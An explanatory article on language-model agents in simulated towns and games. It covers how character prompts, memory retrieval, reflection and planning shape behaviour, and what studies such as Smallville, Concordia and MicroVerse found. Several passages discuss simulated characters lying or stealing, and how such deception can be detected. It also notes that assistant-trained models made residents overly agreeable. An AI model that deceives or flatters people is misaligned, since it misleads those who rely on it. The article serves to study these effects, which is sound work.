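# Language-model agents in simulated societies: how prompts and memory shape their behaviour

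## What a language-model agent in a simulated society consists of

A simulated society is a computer program in which several characters act in a shared world and respond to one another. Since 2023, many researchers have used large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decide what the characters do. The worlds include small towns, bluffing games, markets and imitation social networks. Each character has a written description and usually some record of its past. The researchers watch which characters cooperate, spread rumours or steal.

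Social simulation is much older than language models. In Thomas Schelling's models of segregation, and in the artificial society that Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996, simple agents followed rules that researchers wrote by hand, and their interactions produced large-scale patterns. Characters in video games such as *The Sims* also follow hand-written rules, but *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can write enough rules to cover everything that might happen in an open world.

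A language model fills that gap because it can produce a plausible next action for almost any situation described in words. However, this makes behaviour harder to explain. A researcher can look up the rule that made a rule-based agent steal, but a language-model character might steal because of the model, the character's description, its record of the past, what the other characters did, or the rules of the world.

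### The model, the character and the agent

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In symbols, the model computes $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far. A program generates a sentence by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer fixed during training.

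The character is the person or role that the model is told to play. It exists as text in the character prompt, a standing description of who the character is and what it wants, which the program sends to the model at every turn. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) simulates a town of ten residents, each described in a short paragraph. Kade, a "risk researcher", is meant to gamble resources on uncertain outcomes and publish the results. Lovely, a "community anchor", is meant to organise events and preserve the town's history. One model can play both because the program sends it a different prompt for each character.

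The agent is the program that connects a language model to a simulated world. It repeatedly shows the model a situation and carries out the action the model chooses. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* similarly defines agents that do office work or programming as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The word "agent" can suggest more than this, and Park and colleagues explain in a footnote that phrases such as "the agent goes to the café" are shorthand and imply no genuine agency.

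### One turn in a simulated town

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. Oskar runs the bakery in a simulated town. On Tuesday he borrowed 20 coins from a neighbour, Ruth, and promised to repay her on Friday. It is now Friday morning and Oskar's turn to act.

The turn begins with the world engine, the software that holds the state of the world and determines what each action does. It sends Oskar's program a report of what he can see, which is that it is eight o'clock, he is in the bakery, he has 12 coins, and Ruth has just come in and asked for her money. The program then assembles a prompt. The character prompt comes first (Oskar is a baker, proud, and hates owing anyone anything), followed by a few records from his past, including Tuesday's loan, then the engine's report, then a list of actions open to him, such as speaking, paying or walking somewhere. The model receives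 all this as one long text and returns the action "pay Ruth 20 coins". The engine checks this against the state of the world and rejects the payment because Oskar has only 12 coins. It notifies Oskar's program that the payment failed, and Ruth's program that Oskar opened the till and didn't have enough money. Both programs store a record of the event, and the turn passes to Ruth.

Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, put this cycle into mathematical form. Their paper introduced Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind for building such simulations. An agent's action at step $t$ is

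$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(\mathbf{z}_t))$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_t$ is the collection of short texts that describe the agent's situation, $f^a$ is the function that arranges them into a prompt, $p$ is the language model, and the symbol $\sim$ means "is a random draw from". The world's answer has nearly the same form:

$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t)$$

In this second line, $\mathbf{z}_t$ describes the world instead of the agent, and $e_t$ is a sentence stating the result of the attempted action. Another draw then turns that event into an observation for each character who could have noticed it.

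The letter $p$ appears in both lines because in Concordia a language model runs the world as well as the people in it. Vezhnevets and colleagues call the part that runs the world the Game Master, after the player who narrates a tabletop game such as *Dungeons & Dragons*. It keeps the world consistent, tells the agents what they can observe, decides the results of their actions, and settles conflicts when two agents attempt incompatible things. A narrator made only of a language model might let Oskar hand over coins he does not have. Concordia therefore lets the experimenter name quantities, such as money or votes, that the Game Master must track and check, and ordinary program code can do the bookkeeping. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025) describes a later design of the library, which still assumes that each actor takes exactly one action per step but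 lets researchers reassemble the Game Master for a strict test or a loose story.

Akkil and colleagues rely much more on code. Their agents act by choosing from a catalogue of more than 120 tools instead of describing actions in free text, and the software blocks any call that doesn't meet the tool's conditions. Some tools, for example, work only in the right building, even if the model claims it is entitled to use them elsewhere. But the researchers discouraged theft only in the prompt, where they wrote that stealing is illegal and risky. They also supplied a tool for stealing credits, which works whenever the victim is nearby. This difference matters when interpreting the results, because if the software made theft impossible, the absence of theft would not be evidence that the agents were honest.

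### What lasts from one turn to the next

The model's weights normally do not change during a run (one complete execution of a simulation from its starting state). After Oskar's turn, the model retains no trace of him. Everything that persists is either text, such as the character prompt and the stored records, or world state, such as the 12 coins. If Oskar seems to grow bitter towards Ruth over a simulated week, the text that reaches the model has changed. Deleting the records of their quarrels would probably remove the bitterness too, and copying those records into another agent's files might give that agent the same grudge.

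The weights still matter because they supply every habit that nobody wrote down. Vezhnevets and colleagues distinguish routines that an agent holds in words from routines that sit in the weights. An agent can "forget" a routine held in words, because it works only when the words are in the model's input, whereas a routine in the weights works without them. Their example is avoiding obscenity, which an agent may do reliably without any text that defines obscenity. To change such a habit, the researcher has to fine-tune the model (train it further).

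A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can read at once, including the reply it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for its current models. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is roughly 2,500 pages. Windows were far smaller in 2023, when Park and colleagues built their town and judged it impossible to fit an agent's whole past into the prompt.

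Larger windows have not solved the problem for long simulations. In one of the worlds that Akkil and colleagues ran for 15 days, Kade and Lovely took 8,168 actions between them, or roughly 4,000 each. If each action, its result and the surrounding conversation took up 300 tokens, which is a modest guess, one character's history would come to about 1.2 million tokens. That is more than the window of the model that played the character, and the character prompt and tool descriptions need room as well.

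Even when an agent's whole history fits in the context window, the model may use it poorly. Anthropic reports that models recall details less accurately as the text in the window grows, an effect known as context rot. It attributes this partly to the model relating every token to every other, which produces $n^2$ pairs for $n$ tokens, or a trillion pairs for a full window of a million tokens. Sending the whole history at every turn would also make the model process the same early events thousands of times.

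For these reasons, designers usually keep the past in a memory store outside the model and copy only a small part of it into each prompt. The choice of what to copy therefore affects the agent's behaviour. If the record of Tuesday's loan isn't copied into Friday's prompt, Oskar may greet Ruth warmly and ask her what she wants.

### Who is lying when a character lies

Suppose the loan does reach the prompt, the payment fails, and on his next turn Oskar tells Ruth that the till is empty, although he has 12 coins. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argue for describing such behaviour as role play rather than as dishonesty by the model.

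"Role-Play with Large Language Models" argues that a language model enacts a part. In its basic form, a model continues text in the way its training text would lead one to expect. If the text so far describes a character and gives some of that character's speech, the most likely continuation is whatever someone of that description would say next. The part can include beliefs, goals and an intention to deceive, as a role in a play can, but on this account the underlying model has none of these. The paper calls this "role-play all the way down", meaning that the model has no true voice of its own that a user might uncover beneath the parts.

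Shanahan and colleagues also correct the comparison with acting. An actor studies a role in advance, whereas the model resembles an improviser who has not settled who the character is. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a person asks the model to think of an object, questions it and then asks for the answer. If the person regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Each answer had narrowed the range of possible objects, but the model had never settled on one. Oskar's character is similarly unsettled, and until the text decides the matter he might be an honest man in a panic or a habitual cheat. Once the lie enters his stored records, it becomes part of the description that shapes his later turns, so a single random draw on Friday can push him towards being a liar for the rest of the run.

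Shanahan and colleagues also distinguish between ways a character can come to say something false. If nothing in the prompt mentions how much money Oskar has, the model may invent a figure, which should vary when the researcher generates the reply several times. If the prompt contains yesterday's balance of zero, the model is playing an honest man with stale information, and the reply should stay much the same. If the prompt contains the 12 coins and Oskar still pleads poverty, the model is playing a deceiver. To detect deception, they suggest comparing conversations. A dishonest car dealer will mislead one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows, and an investigator who plays both buyers can expose the pattern. Deception is easier to detect in a simulation than in ordinary life because the researchers can read the exact prompt and look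 up the true balance in the world engine.

The prompt may also have encouraged the misconduct. Akkil and colleagues instructed one resident, an intelligence specialist called Blackbox, to "take what you can, broker secrets, and stay several moves ahead". If Blackbox stole something, it could simply be playing its role well. A theft by Lovely, whom they describe as the city's conscience, would point more strongly to some other cause. That cause still might not be the model, because the text that all residents share lists punching and intimidating people among the ways to gain influence, alongside a reminder that violence is criminal.

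Shanahan and colleagues' role-play account describes base models, which are trained only to predict text, and they said it was unclear how further training would affect the account. Most simulations use models that developers have also trained to behave as helpful assistants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea to these models. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, a model playing a character in a simulated town will also tend to behave like the Assistant. Park and colleagues saw a similar effect when their townspeople sometimes spoke too formally, which they traced to the language model. Shanahan allows on his web page *Large Language Models* that changes to these systems could gradually make it more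 legitimate to speak literally of their beliefs.

Shanahan and colleagues point out that an agent playing a character can still do real damage if it has access to email or a bank account, and that a user who has sent money to a fraudster will take little comfort from learning that the model was only playing a role.

### One model or several

To test whether a behaviour comes from the model or the character, researchers can keep the character prompts and change the model. Akkil and colleagues did this with five copies of their town, each with the same ten roles, rules and starting resources. Four copies each used a single model for all ten residents, and the fifth used a mix of models from four companies.

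A difference between two single-model towns can reflect how residents affect one another as well as how the models differ. Each resident has nine neighbours running on the same model, so a small tendency to retaliate, for example, could escalate into conflict across the town. The mixed town helps to separate these effects. Kade runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and has the same role both there and in the all-Claude town, but has different neighbours. A change in Kade's conduct between the two would therefore suggest the neighbours' influence, or chance if the researchers compare only one run of each. The comparison between models has a small flaw because the prompt tells each resident which model powers its "brain", so its wording differs slightly between models.

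### Standing in for people, and studying AI

Researchers build these societies for different reasons, and the reason determines what counts as a good result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 such simulations, distinguishes studies that use models as proxies for humans from studies of how the AI systems themselves behave. It also identifies work in which designers engineer a society to show a target behaviour, and work that only describes how AI societies of any kind act.

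To explain why language models might stand in for people, Vezhnevets and colleagues borrow a theory from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. It holds that people act as if they were asking themselves what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what a person like them does in that situation. A model trained on a vast amount of human culture might answer these questions realistically if the prompt supplies the person's history. The researchers consider comparison with new data on real people the best evidence of whether it does, and they warn that a model may reproduce stereotypes of a group instead of the group's actual experience.

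Akkil and colleagues instead use a simulated town to test the agents themselves, so its residents do not need to resemble human townspeople. They expect businesses to run many AI agents, including some from rival companies, together for weeks or months, and they doubt that short tests of one model at a time can show how such a population will behave.

The same run can therefore succeed for one purpose and fail for the other. If every baker in a simulated town repaid every debt in full, an economist studying small-town credit would have good reason to distrust the simulation. A company planning to let the same model handle its customers' payments would want to know whether the model would stay as honest with a different character prompt.

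## How prompts and memory keep a character going

Whether Oskar treats Ruth as a creditor or as an ordinary customer depends on which of his records the program copies into Friday's prompt. The best-known rule for choosing records comes from Smallville, a simulated town where Park and colleagues ran 25 characters on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. Later simulations have kept much of the design. The review *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes retrieval by relevance, recency or importance as common, and *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) still uses a language model to score every record's importance.

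### The memory stream and its scoring rule

Each Smallville resident has a memory stream, a list of records in plain English. Every record includes the times when the program created it and last retrieved it. Most are observations of something the character did or saw, such as "The refrigerator is empty".

Park and colleagues wrote one paragraph about each resident, and the program split it at the semicolons and stored each piece as one of the resident's first memories. John Lin, who keeps the pharmacy, began with memories that he loves his family and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The prompts also include a paragraph on the character's goals and disposition, but the program generates it from the memory stream, so it can change during the run. In *MicroVerse* (2026), reflection can revise an agent's current identity but not its separate initial profile.

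When a character has to act, the program scores the records in the stream against the current situation and copies the highest-scoring ones into the prompt, as many as fit. The score is

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{1}\cdot\text{recency} + \alpha_{2}\cdot\text{importance} + \alpha_{3}\cdot\text{relevance}$$

Recency is $0.995^{h}$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the record. Importance is a whole number from 1 (brushing one's teeth) to 10 (a break-up or a college acceptance), which the language model assigns when the program creates the record. Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the current situation. To calculate it, the program converts both texts into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and takes the cosine of the angle between them. The program then rescales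 each quantity so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights $\alpha$ to 1.

Suppose Oskar's stream holds three records when Ruth asks for her money at eight on Friday morning. The importance and relevance figures below are invented, and each arrow points from a raw value to its rescaled value.

| Record | Hours since last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
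|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed 20 coins from Ruth, to repay on Friday | 72 | 0.697 → 0.00 | 6 → 0.57 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 1.57 |
| Took the loaves out of the oven | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 1.17 |
| Heard that his daughter is leaving town | 24 | 0.887 → 0.64 | 9 → 1.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.64 |

If the prompt has room for two records, it includes the daughter's news and the loan. If it has room for only one, it leaves out the loan, and Oskar may talk to his creditor about his daughter instead. The loan is by far the most relevant record, but it ranks second because it is the oldest and the rescaling sets its recency to zero. Raw recency decays slowly, taking about 138 hours (nearly six days) to halve, but the rescaling stretches even small differences across the whole range from 0 to 1. With hundreds of records, older ones would usually set the minimum, and the rescaling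 would lower the loan's score less.

Small changes would put the loan first. If the program had also retrieved it at eight on Thursday evening, perhaps because somebody mentioned money, its recency would have been measured from then. The loan would then score 2.08, against 1.17 for the loaves and 1.00 for the daughter's news. Retrieving a record therefore makes it more likely to be retrieved again. Doubling the weight on relevance would also put the loan first.

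An exercise in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has students run the same scenario with a standard memory and with one biased towards negative events, to see how a subtle change in weighting can alter what an agent does. *BotVerse* (2026), a simulator of social media accounts, leaves relevance out of the score and bases importance on a post's likes and reposts. A popular post can therefore keep returning to an agent's prompt whatever the conversation is about.

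### Reflection and planning

Characters with only observations in memory made shallow choices. Park and colleagues asked Klaus Mueller, a student, which acquaintance he would spend an hour with, and he named Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but barely knew. His memory stream contained many sightings of Wolfgang but no statement of what Klaus cared about, which is the kind of statement reflection adds.

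The program adds up the importance scores of recent events and starts a reflection when the total passes 150. That takes about 75 events like tidying a room (rated 2), or 19 like asking someone on a date (rated 8). Reflections happened two or three times per game day. The program shows the model the 100 most recent records and asks which three high-level questions they could answer. It then searches for records relevant to each question and asks the model for insights, along with the numbers of the records that support them. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. With such reflections in his stream, Klaus chose to spend the hour with Maria, who also does research.

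The program stores each insight as a new record with pointers to its evidence. Later reflections can use earlier ones as evidence, so a conclusion may be several steps away from anything the character saw.

Without a plan, the model chooses each action afresh, and Klaus eats lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one, because lunch is plausible at each of those moments. To prevent this, the program prompts the model for the day's agenda in five to eight parts, then divides the parts into hours and the hours into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. It stores these plans in the memory stream too. At each step the model also chooses whether the character should carry on or react to something new, and after a reaction the program rewrites the rest of the plan. For example, when John Lin sees his son Eddy walking in the garden, the program retrieves and summarises what John knows about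 Eddy, including that Eddy is composing music for a class, and the model has John ask how the piece is going.

### Two days in Smallville

Park and colleagues planted two pieces of news and then ran the whole town for two game days. They wrote into Sam Moore's memory stream that he was running for mayor, and into Isabella Rodriguez's that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café where she works. At the end, the researchers interviewed all 25 residents and searched their memory streams for the conversations in which they had heard the news. Eight residents (32%) knew about Sam's candidacy and thirteen (52%) knew about the party, up from one each, and none of them had made it up.

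The researchers also counted how many of the 300 possible pairs among the 25 residents knew each other. The number rose from about 50 (16.7%) to 222 (74%). Of the 453 answers residents gave about whom they knew, six (1.3%) were made up.

Residents also embellished things they did know. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, though nobody had told her so. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, a detail about the eighteenth-century economist that came from the model's training rather than from her records.

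Isabella invited twelve residents and five came. Three of the seven absentees, including a painter who was busy with an upcoming show, said they had other commitments. The other four said they were interested, but they had not planned to attend.

This was a single run, so it shows that news can spread through such a town but not how often or how far it usually would. The model may also have made the news spread more easily. Park and colleagues suspected that training it to follow instructions had made the residents too cooperative. Isabella rarely refused a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading that didn't match her interests, and when later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Her interests probably changed partly because the model was agreeable and partly because other characters made suggestions that her memory preserved.

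Some odd behaviour came from how the researchers described the world. Residents walked in on one another in a bathroom meant for one person, because the label "dorm bathroom" suggests a room for several. Park and colleagues thought renaming it a "one-person bathroom" would probably solve the problem.

### Removing one part at a time

To test what each part of the design contributed, Park and colleagues interviewed residents at the end of a two-day run, using four versions of the program. One had the full memory stream, one lacked reflections, one lacked both reflections and plans, and one had no access to the stream. The questions tested self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions ("Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?") and reflections. For comparison, the researchers paid one online worker per resident to watch a replay of that resident's life and answer in character.

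One hundred other people then each watched the replay of one resident, read the five competing answers to one question of each type, and ranked them from most to least believable. The researchers converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a system Xbox Live uses to rank players.

| Source of the answers | TrueSkill score |
|---|---|
| Full program | 29.89 |
| Without reflections | 26.88 |
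| Without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Human workers in character | 22.95 |
| Without any stored records | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the human workers and the program without records. If the researchers used TrueSkill's default settings, the full program would beat the version without reflections in about 69% of comparisons and the version without records in about 93%. Park and colleagues describe the second gap as eight standard deviations, which makes it sound larger than it is, because the standard deviation they used is TrueSkill's uncertainty about a score, and that shrinks as more people submit rankings.

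The model, the characters and their pasts were the same in all four versions, so the experiment is good evidence that each type of record changes how a character answers questions. It is weaker evidence about how the character would act, because all four versions drew on a past that the full program had produced. If the characters had lacked reflections from the first morning, the town might have developed quite differently. Park and colleagues expected that separate runs would have shown larger differences.

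Believability is a limited measure. The raters could read a resident's entire memory stream and penalise answers that contradicted it, so their rankings probably reflect coherence. But they were judging whether an answer suited a fictional person, and they had no real person's behaviour to compare it to. An answer can also be believable and false, like Isabella's claim about the announcement. The win over the human workers is weak evidence of human-level performance, because Park and colleagues intended those workers only as a check on basic competence and had to replace four of the 25 sets of answers.

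Believability also depends on the model. In *Sentipolis*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the 25-resident town with newer models and gave each resident a stored emotional state to prevent what they call emotional amnesia, in which two characters quarrel and then meet again as if nothing had happened. Their program tags each new record with the resident's current emotion and halves that emotion every two hours, so a quarter of Oskar's anger at Ruth would remain after four hours. In simulations covering 12 hours, scores for emotional continuity roughly doubled. Believability rose with GPT-5.2 and Grok but fell with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Three language models assigned the scores, and human annotators largely agreed with them.

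### Other ways to store a past

Some simulations use no scoring formula and just show the model a log of recent events. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) gave each of five agents a log of its own last ten rounds and the five latest entries from each of the other four. The agents earn energy by answering exam questions, use it up with every token they generate, and drop out when it reaches zero.

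When Hansen and colleagues removed all history from the prompts, the share of attempted questions that were hard rose from 38% to 57% among agents told to maximise their own energy, and from 36% to 58% among those told to maximise the group's. A correct answer to a hard question earns the most, but a wrong answer earns nothing, and without that history an agent could not see that it had just failed several. This result is easier to interpret than a believability rating because it concerns what the agents did, in five runs per condition that drew on the same questions. It doesn't show whether an agent's own history or the history of the others mattered more, since the researchers removed both.

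A short log can cover a long time if little happens. The agents in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) manage a fishery in monthly rounds, and their programs fetch ten records based on recency and the current phase of the round. In the sixth month, an agent called Julia can therefore still see an April agreement to catch at most five tons of fish per person. Ten records might cover less than a morning for a baker who acts every few minutes.

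A rolling summary has no fixed limit on how far back it can reach, because the model keeps rewriting it. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), agents move around a space containing a bar that can become too crowded. At each of 1,000 steps, the model writes a new memory text for every agent, and the program puts it into that agent's next prompt. All the agents use the same model and start without memories, differing only in name and position. If they later behave like different people, the differences must have come from their names and starting positions, chance, and what the agents wrote and heard. *PolicySim* (2026), a simulator of social networks, combines a short-term memory with a long-term one that the model summarises.

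Another option is to let the model search the character's records. In *Generalized Multi-agent Social Simulation Framework* (2025), the model writes its own keywords and the program fetches the closest matches for each. The model then extracts the points relevant to the task, and the character acts on those. Akkil and colleagues keep events, diaries and relationships in separate stores, and their agents look up past events with explicit retrieval calls. The weakness is that the model has to make the right request. If nothing in the prompt suggests that Oskar owes money, the model is unlikely to look up his debts.

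An index reduces this risk by listing everything available. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, built one for agents that do practical tasks, such as household chores in a text-based world. The index gives the model every short lesson that the program has drawn from earlier tasks, each with a reference to its source task. The prompt includes an instruction to open the full record when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed attempt. *MemoryForge* (2026) also stores a character's past at several levels of detail, from summaries of whole periods of life down to individual conversations.

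Concordia, the Google DeepMind library, keeps the memory design of Smallville but adds a layer between the memory and the action. Vezhnevets and colleagues build an agent from components, each of which maintains a short text on one subject, such as the character's identity, current plan or finances. Component $i$ updates its text according to

$$z^{i}_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^{i}(\mathbf{z}_t, \mathbf{m}_t))$$

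where $\mathbf{m}_t$ is the agent's whole memory, $\mathbf{z}_t$ is the current set of component texts, and $f^{i}$ turns them into a question for the language model $p$. The model then chooses the action from the component texts alone. A finance component for Oskar could query the memory about his debts at every turn and produce the line "Oskar owes Ruth 20 coins", even if nobody had mentioned money. The researcher thus decides in advance which subjects always reach the prompt. Components can also contain ordinary code, such as a hunger component that counts calories, and the researcher can update some of them less often to keep the character steadier.

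Concordia's Game Master also has components and a memory, so the simulated world can fail in the same ways as the agents in it. A customer might break Oskar's window on Friday. If the Game Master isn't required to track the window and doesn't retrieve the event on Saturday, the window may be intact again.

### Records that never reach the prompt

Retrieval failed in Smallville too. Rajiv Patel had heard about Sam's candidacy, but he told the interviewers only that he hadn't been following the election closely. For Tom Moreno, the program retrieved a plan to discuss the election with Isabella at her party but not the record that there was a party, so he wasn't sure it was happening.

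Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, designed tests to separate this failure from others. They gave four memory systems short texts and then asked questions about the texts. A language model checked whether the system had stored the necessary fact, kept its critical details and retrieved it, and whether the answering model had used it correctly. On a hand-graded sample, the checking model identified the type of error correctly 98.4% of the time.

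In one test, a user mentions a fedora, a beanie and a bucket hat in separate conversations and later asks which hats to pack for mixed weather. In another, the facts form a chain in which drinking espresso leads to phoning one's mother, then planning a day trip, packing snacks and taking photographs. Both tests mainly produced retrieval failures. The chain is hard for similarity search because a question about espresso doesn't resemble a record about photographs. Much social reasoning involves chains like this, as when one character resents another because of something a third person did.

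Retrieving more records helped with the test about hats but did little for most other tests. It also introduced a new error. When Garg and colleagues asked about someone who did not appear in the memory store, the answering model sometimes answered that it had no memory of the person and then described somebody else's habits. This mistake could start a false rumour in a simulated town.

### Summaries that lose a condition

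Thorne, a character in the tests, builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. A memory system reduced this to two facts: he builds automatons, and he keeps a motivation chart on the wall. When Garg and colleagues asked whether he would start an automaton with his motivation at 5 out of 10, the model replied that he probably wouldn't begin a full build but might tinker. The correct answer was no, but the memory system had not stored the threshold needed to determine this.

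In the harder version of this test, which spreads the rule over three sentences, all four systems compressed too much. Using a stronger language model inside the memory system did not generally help, and sometimes hurt by producing long records that cluttered the prompt. Storing every conversation word for word avoids summary errors because nothing is summarized, but it did worst on the hats and the chains, where the answer depends on connecting scattered facts. The tests were designed to provoke failures, so the results show where memory systems fail but not how often they would fail in an ordinary simulation.

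If a character's memory drops the condition from a promise, a relationship can change. Suppose Oskar tells Ruth that he will pay her on Friday if the mill pays him first, but her program stores only that he will pay on Friday. If the mill doesn't pay him and he misses Friday, Ruth has a grievance that came from neither the character prompts nor the researchers. A rolling summary is especially vulnerable to this error because it doesn't keep the original sentence. Smallville's memory stream keeps observations alongside reflections, so a later search could still find what Oskar said.

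### Mistakes that return as conduct

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how closely agents repeat what they find in their records. The agents wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, planned a car's path, or classified attacks on a computer network. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output, whether or not the old output was correct. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. They then compared four rules for adding new records to the store.

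| Rule for adding records | Hospital questions answered correctly | Successful driving plans | Network attacks classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add what agrees with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding everything was worse than adding nothing in all three jobs, though the difference was negligible in the third. To check that stored errors were responsible, the researchers repeated the driving test with the outputs in the retrieved records replaced by correct ones. Agents using the corrected records did better from the start, and the gap widened over time for those that stored everything.

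Deleting records worked well when the judge of each record was reliable. Xiong and colleagues removed records that the hospital agent seldom retrieved or that had led to poor answers, which cut its store from 1,012 records to 248 and raised its accuracy from 38.9% to 42.9%. When the judge was a language model, deleting records based on past results lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

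These agents had tasks with known answers, but there is no correct answer for how a character should behave. Oskar's lie about the empty till can't be scored as an error, and a researcher who deleted it would be rewriting the character. Experience-following may even help give a character a recognisable personality, and it would explain how one lie to Ruth could lead Oskar to tell more.

Mistakes may be harder to remove once the model has turned them into general rules. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which a wrong rule leads to a wrong action, the program stores the action, and the model later derives the same wrong rule from that record. Deleting the original rule doesn't break the loop because the action is still stored. Wang and colleagues compared agents that kept such rules with agents that wrote them for a single task and then discarded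 them.

Discarding the rules worked better in all four settings tested. On household tasks, agents using Llama 4 Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when they discarded their rules and 26.7% when they kept them. With Qwen3-Coder-Next the difference was much smaller, at 96.0% against 92.7%. The evidence for the loop itself is weaker. Earlier faulty rules were associated with later ones, as the loop would predict, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

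These results seem to conflict with those from Smallville, where stored reflections improved the ratings, but the two experiments measured different things. The Smallville ratings were based on interviews, and a reflection about Klaus's dedication to research helps him give a coherent one. The household tasks tested whether a stored rule worked. Stored reflections could therefore make a character more coherent while making its beliefs about the town less accurate.

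Lee and colleagues examined 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared the successful and failed attempts and found that in 184 cases (52%) the agent had followed something in its memory. The stored item was wrong in 70 of these. In the others, the agent misused a valid item (45), applied it where it didn't belong (41) or overlooked a better one (28). One wrong rule was that a task was finished once an object stood beside a lit lamp, although the record the model had derived it from showed otherwise.

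The remaining 171 failures had no visible link to memory. Language-model agents vary from one attempt to the next, and when they repeated the tasks without any memory, they failed 9.7% of those they had usually solved before. They failed 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% when they could also open the original records.

Smallville's reflections also point to their evidence, but the program scores every record separately, so a reflection can reach the prompt without the observations behind it. For example, Oskar's stream might include the reflection that Ruth is always hounding him for money, even though it points to only one visit, on the day he had promised to pay.

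## Tests of whether a character stays the same

Character drift is a change over time in how an agent describes itself or acts, compared with its original character prompt. Suppose Oskar's program keeps retrieving the reflection that Ruth is always hounding him, and after a week he crosses the street to avoid her. He might still talk like a proud baker and call himself honest while paying nobody back. A researcher who scored only his speech would miss the large drift that checking his payments would reveal.

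### Four things that can change

To test a character's style, or how it talks, researchers often have a second language model score how well the character's lines match its description. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes PersonaScore, an automated measure of how closely agents keep to their assigned characters. Researchers can also check features of the text directly. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long programming sessions and found that they broke required formats and padded their output.

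Stated beliefs are what the model says about the world, or about how a character would act in it. A researcher can ask for them before a simulation starts and compare the answers with what happens.

Researchers track what a character says it is (its self-description) by repeating a personality questionnaire at intervals or by asking who is speaking. Some agents also have an identity file, a stored self-description that they may edit, and researchers can compare its successive versions.

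Conduct is what the character does. In a simulated town, the world engine logs the character's actions, so the researcher can count coins paid or promises broken. Conduct is hard to separate from style in a conversation-only test, because the character can only speak.

### Characters that edit their own rules

*MicroVerse*, published in August 2026, tracks changes in self-description. Its 25 characters live in a desert on a 50-by-50 grid and die if they run out of water. They range from the deeply helpful, such as a teacher searching for her scattered pupils, to the ruthless. Each has a profile that lists values, goals, a personality and usually one or two moral boundaries. Vell, a soft-spoken poisoner, has one: "I will not kill a child." The world engine doesn't enforce these boundaries, so any character can break them.

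The program keeps two copies of every profile, an original that never changes and a current version that starts out identical. The character can edit the current version only during reflection, when the model is given both copies and some important memories. As in Smallville, an importance threshold triggers reflection.

In the first experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 played all the characters in nine runs of up to 300 turns, with three runs at each of three rates of water loss. The population needed 25 units of water per turn when each character lost one unit, 50 when each lost two, and 75 when each lost three. A central siphon supplied about 37 units per turn, which was enough only at the lowest rate.

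The characters added 111 moral boundaries across the nine runs. The largest group, 27 (24%), concerned self-deception. Seraveth, an exiled negotiator, wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Drusa, a cult leader, resolved not to use "spiritual language to mask the will to power".

The model's training or the reflection prompt could have produced the same rules, so the rules don't show that hardship taught the characters something about themselves. The prompt never mentions self-deception, but it shows the model two versions of a character and asks whether the character has changed, which encourages introspection. To separate these causes, the researchers would need to run the same desert simulation with agents that have no assigned character, which they haven't yet done. If those agents also wrote rules against self-deception, Drusa's cult and Seraveth's exile would explain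 little about why the rules appeared. The researchers also chose the category after reading the rules, and nobody has repeated the sorting independently.

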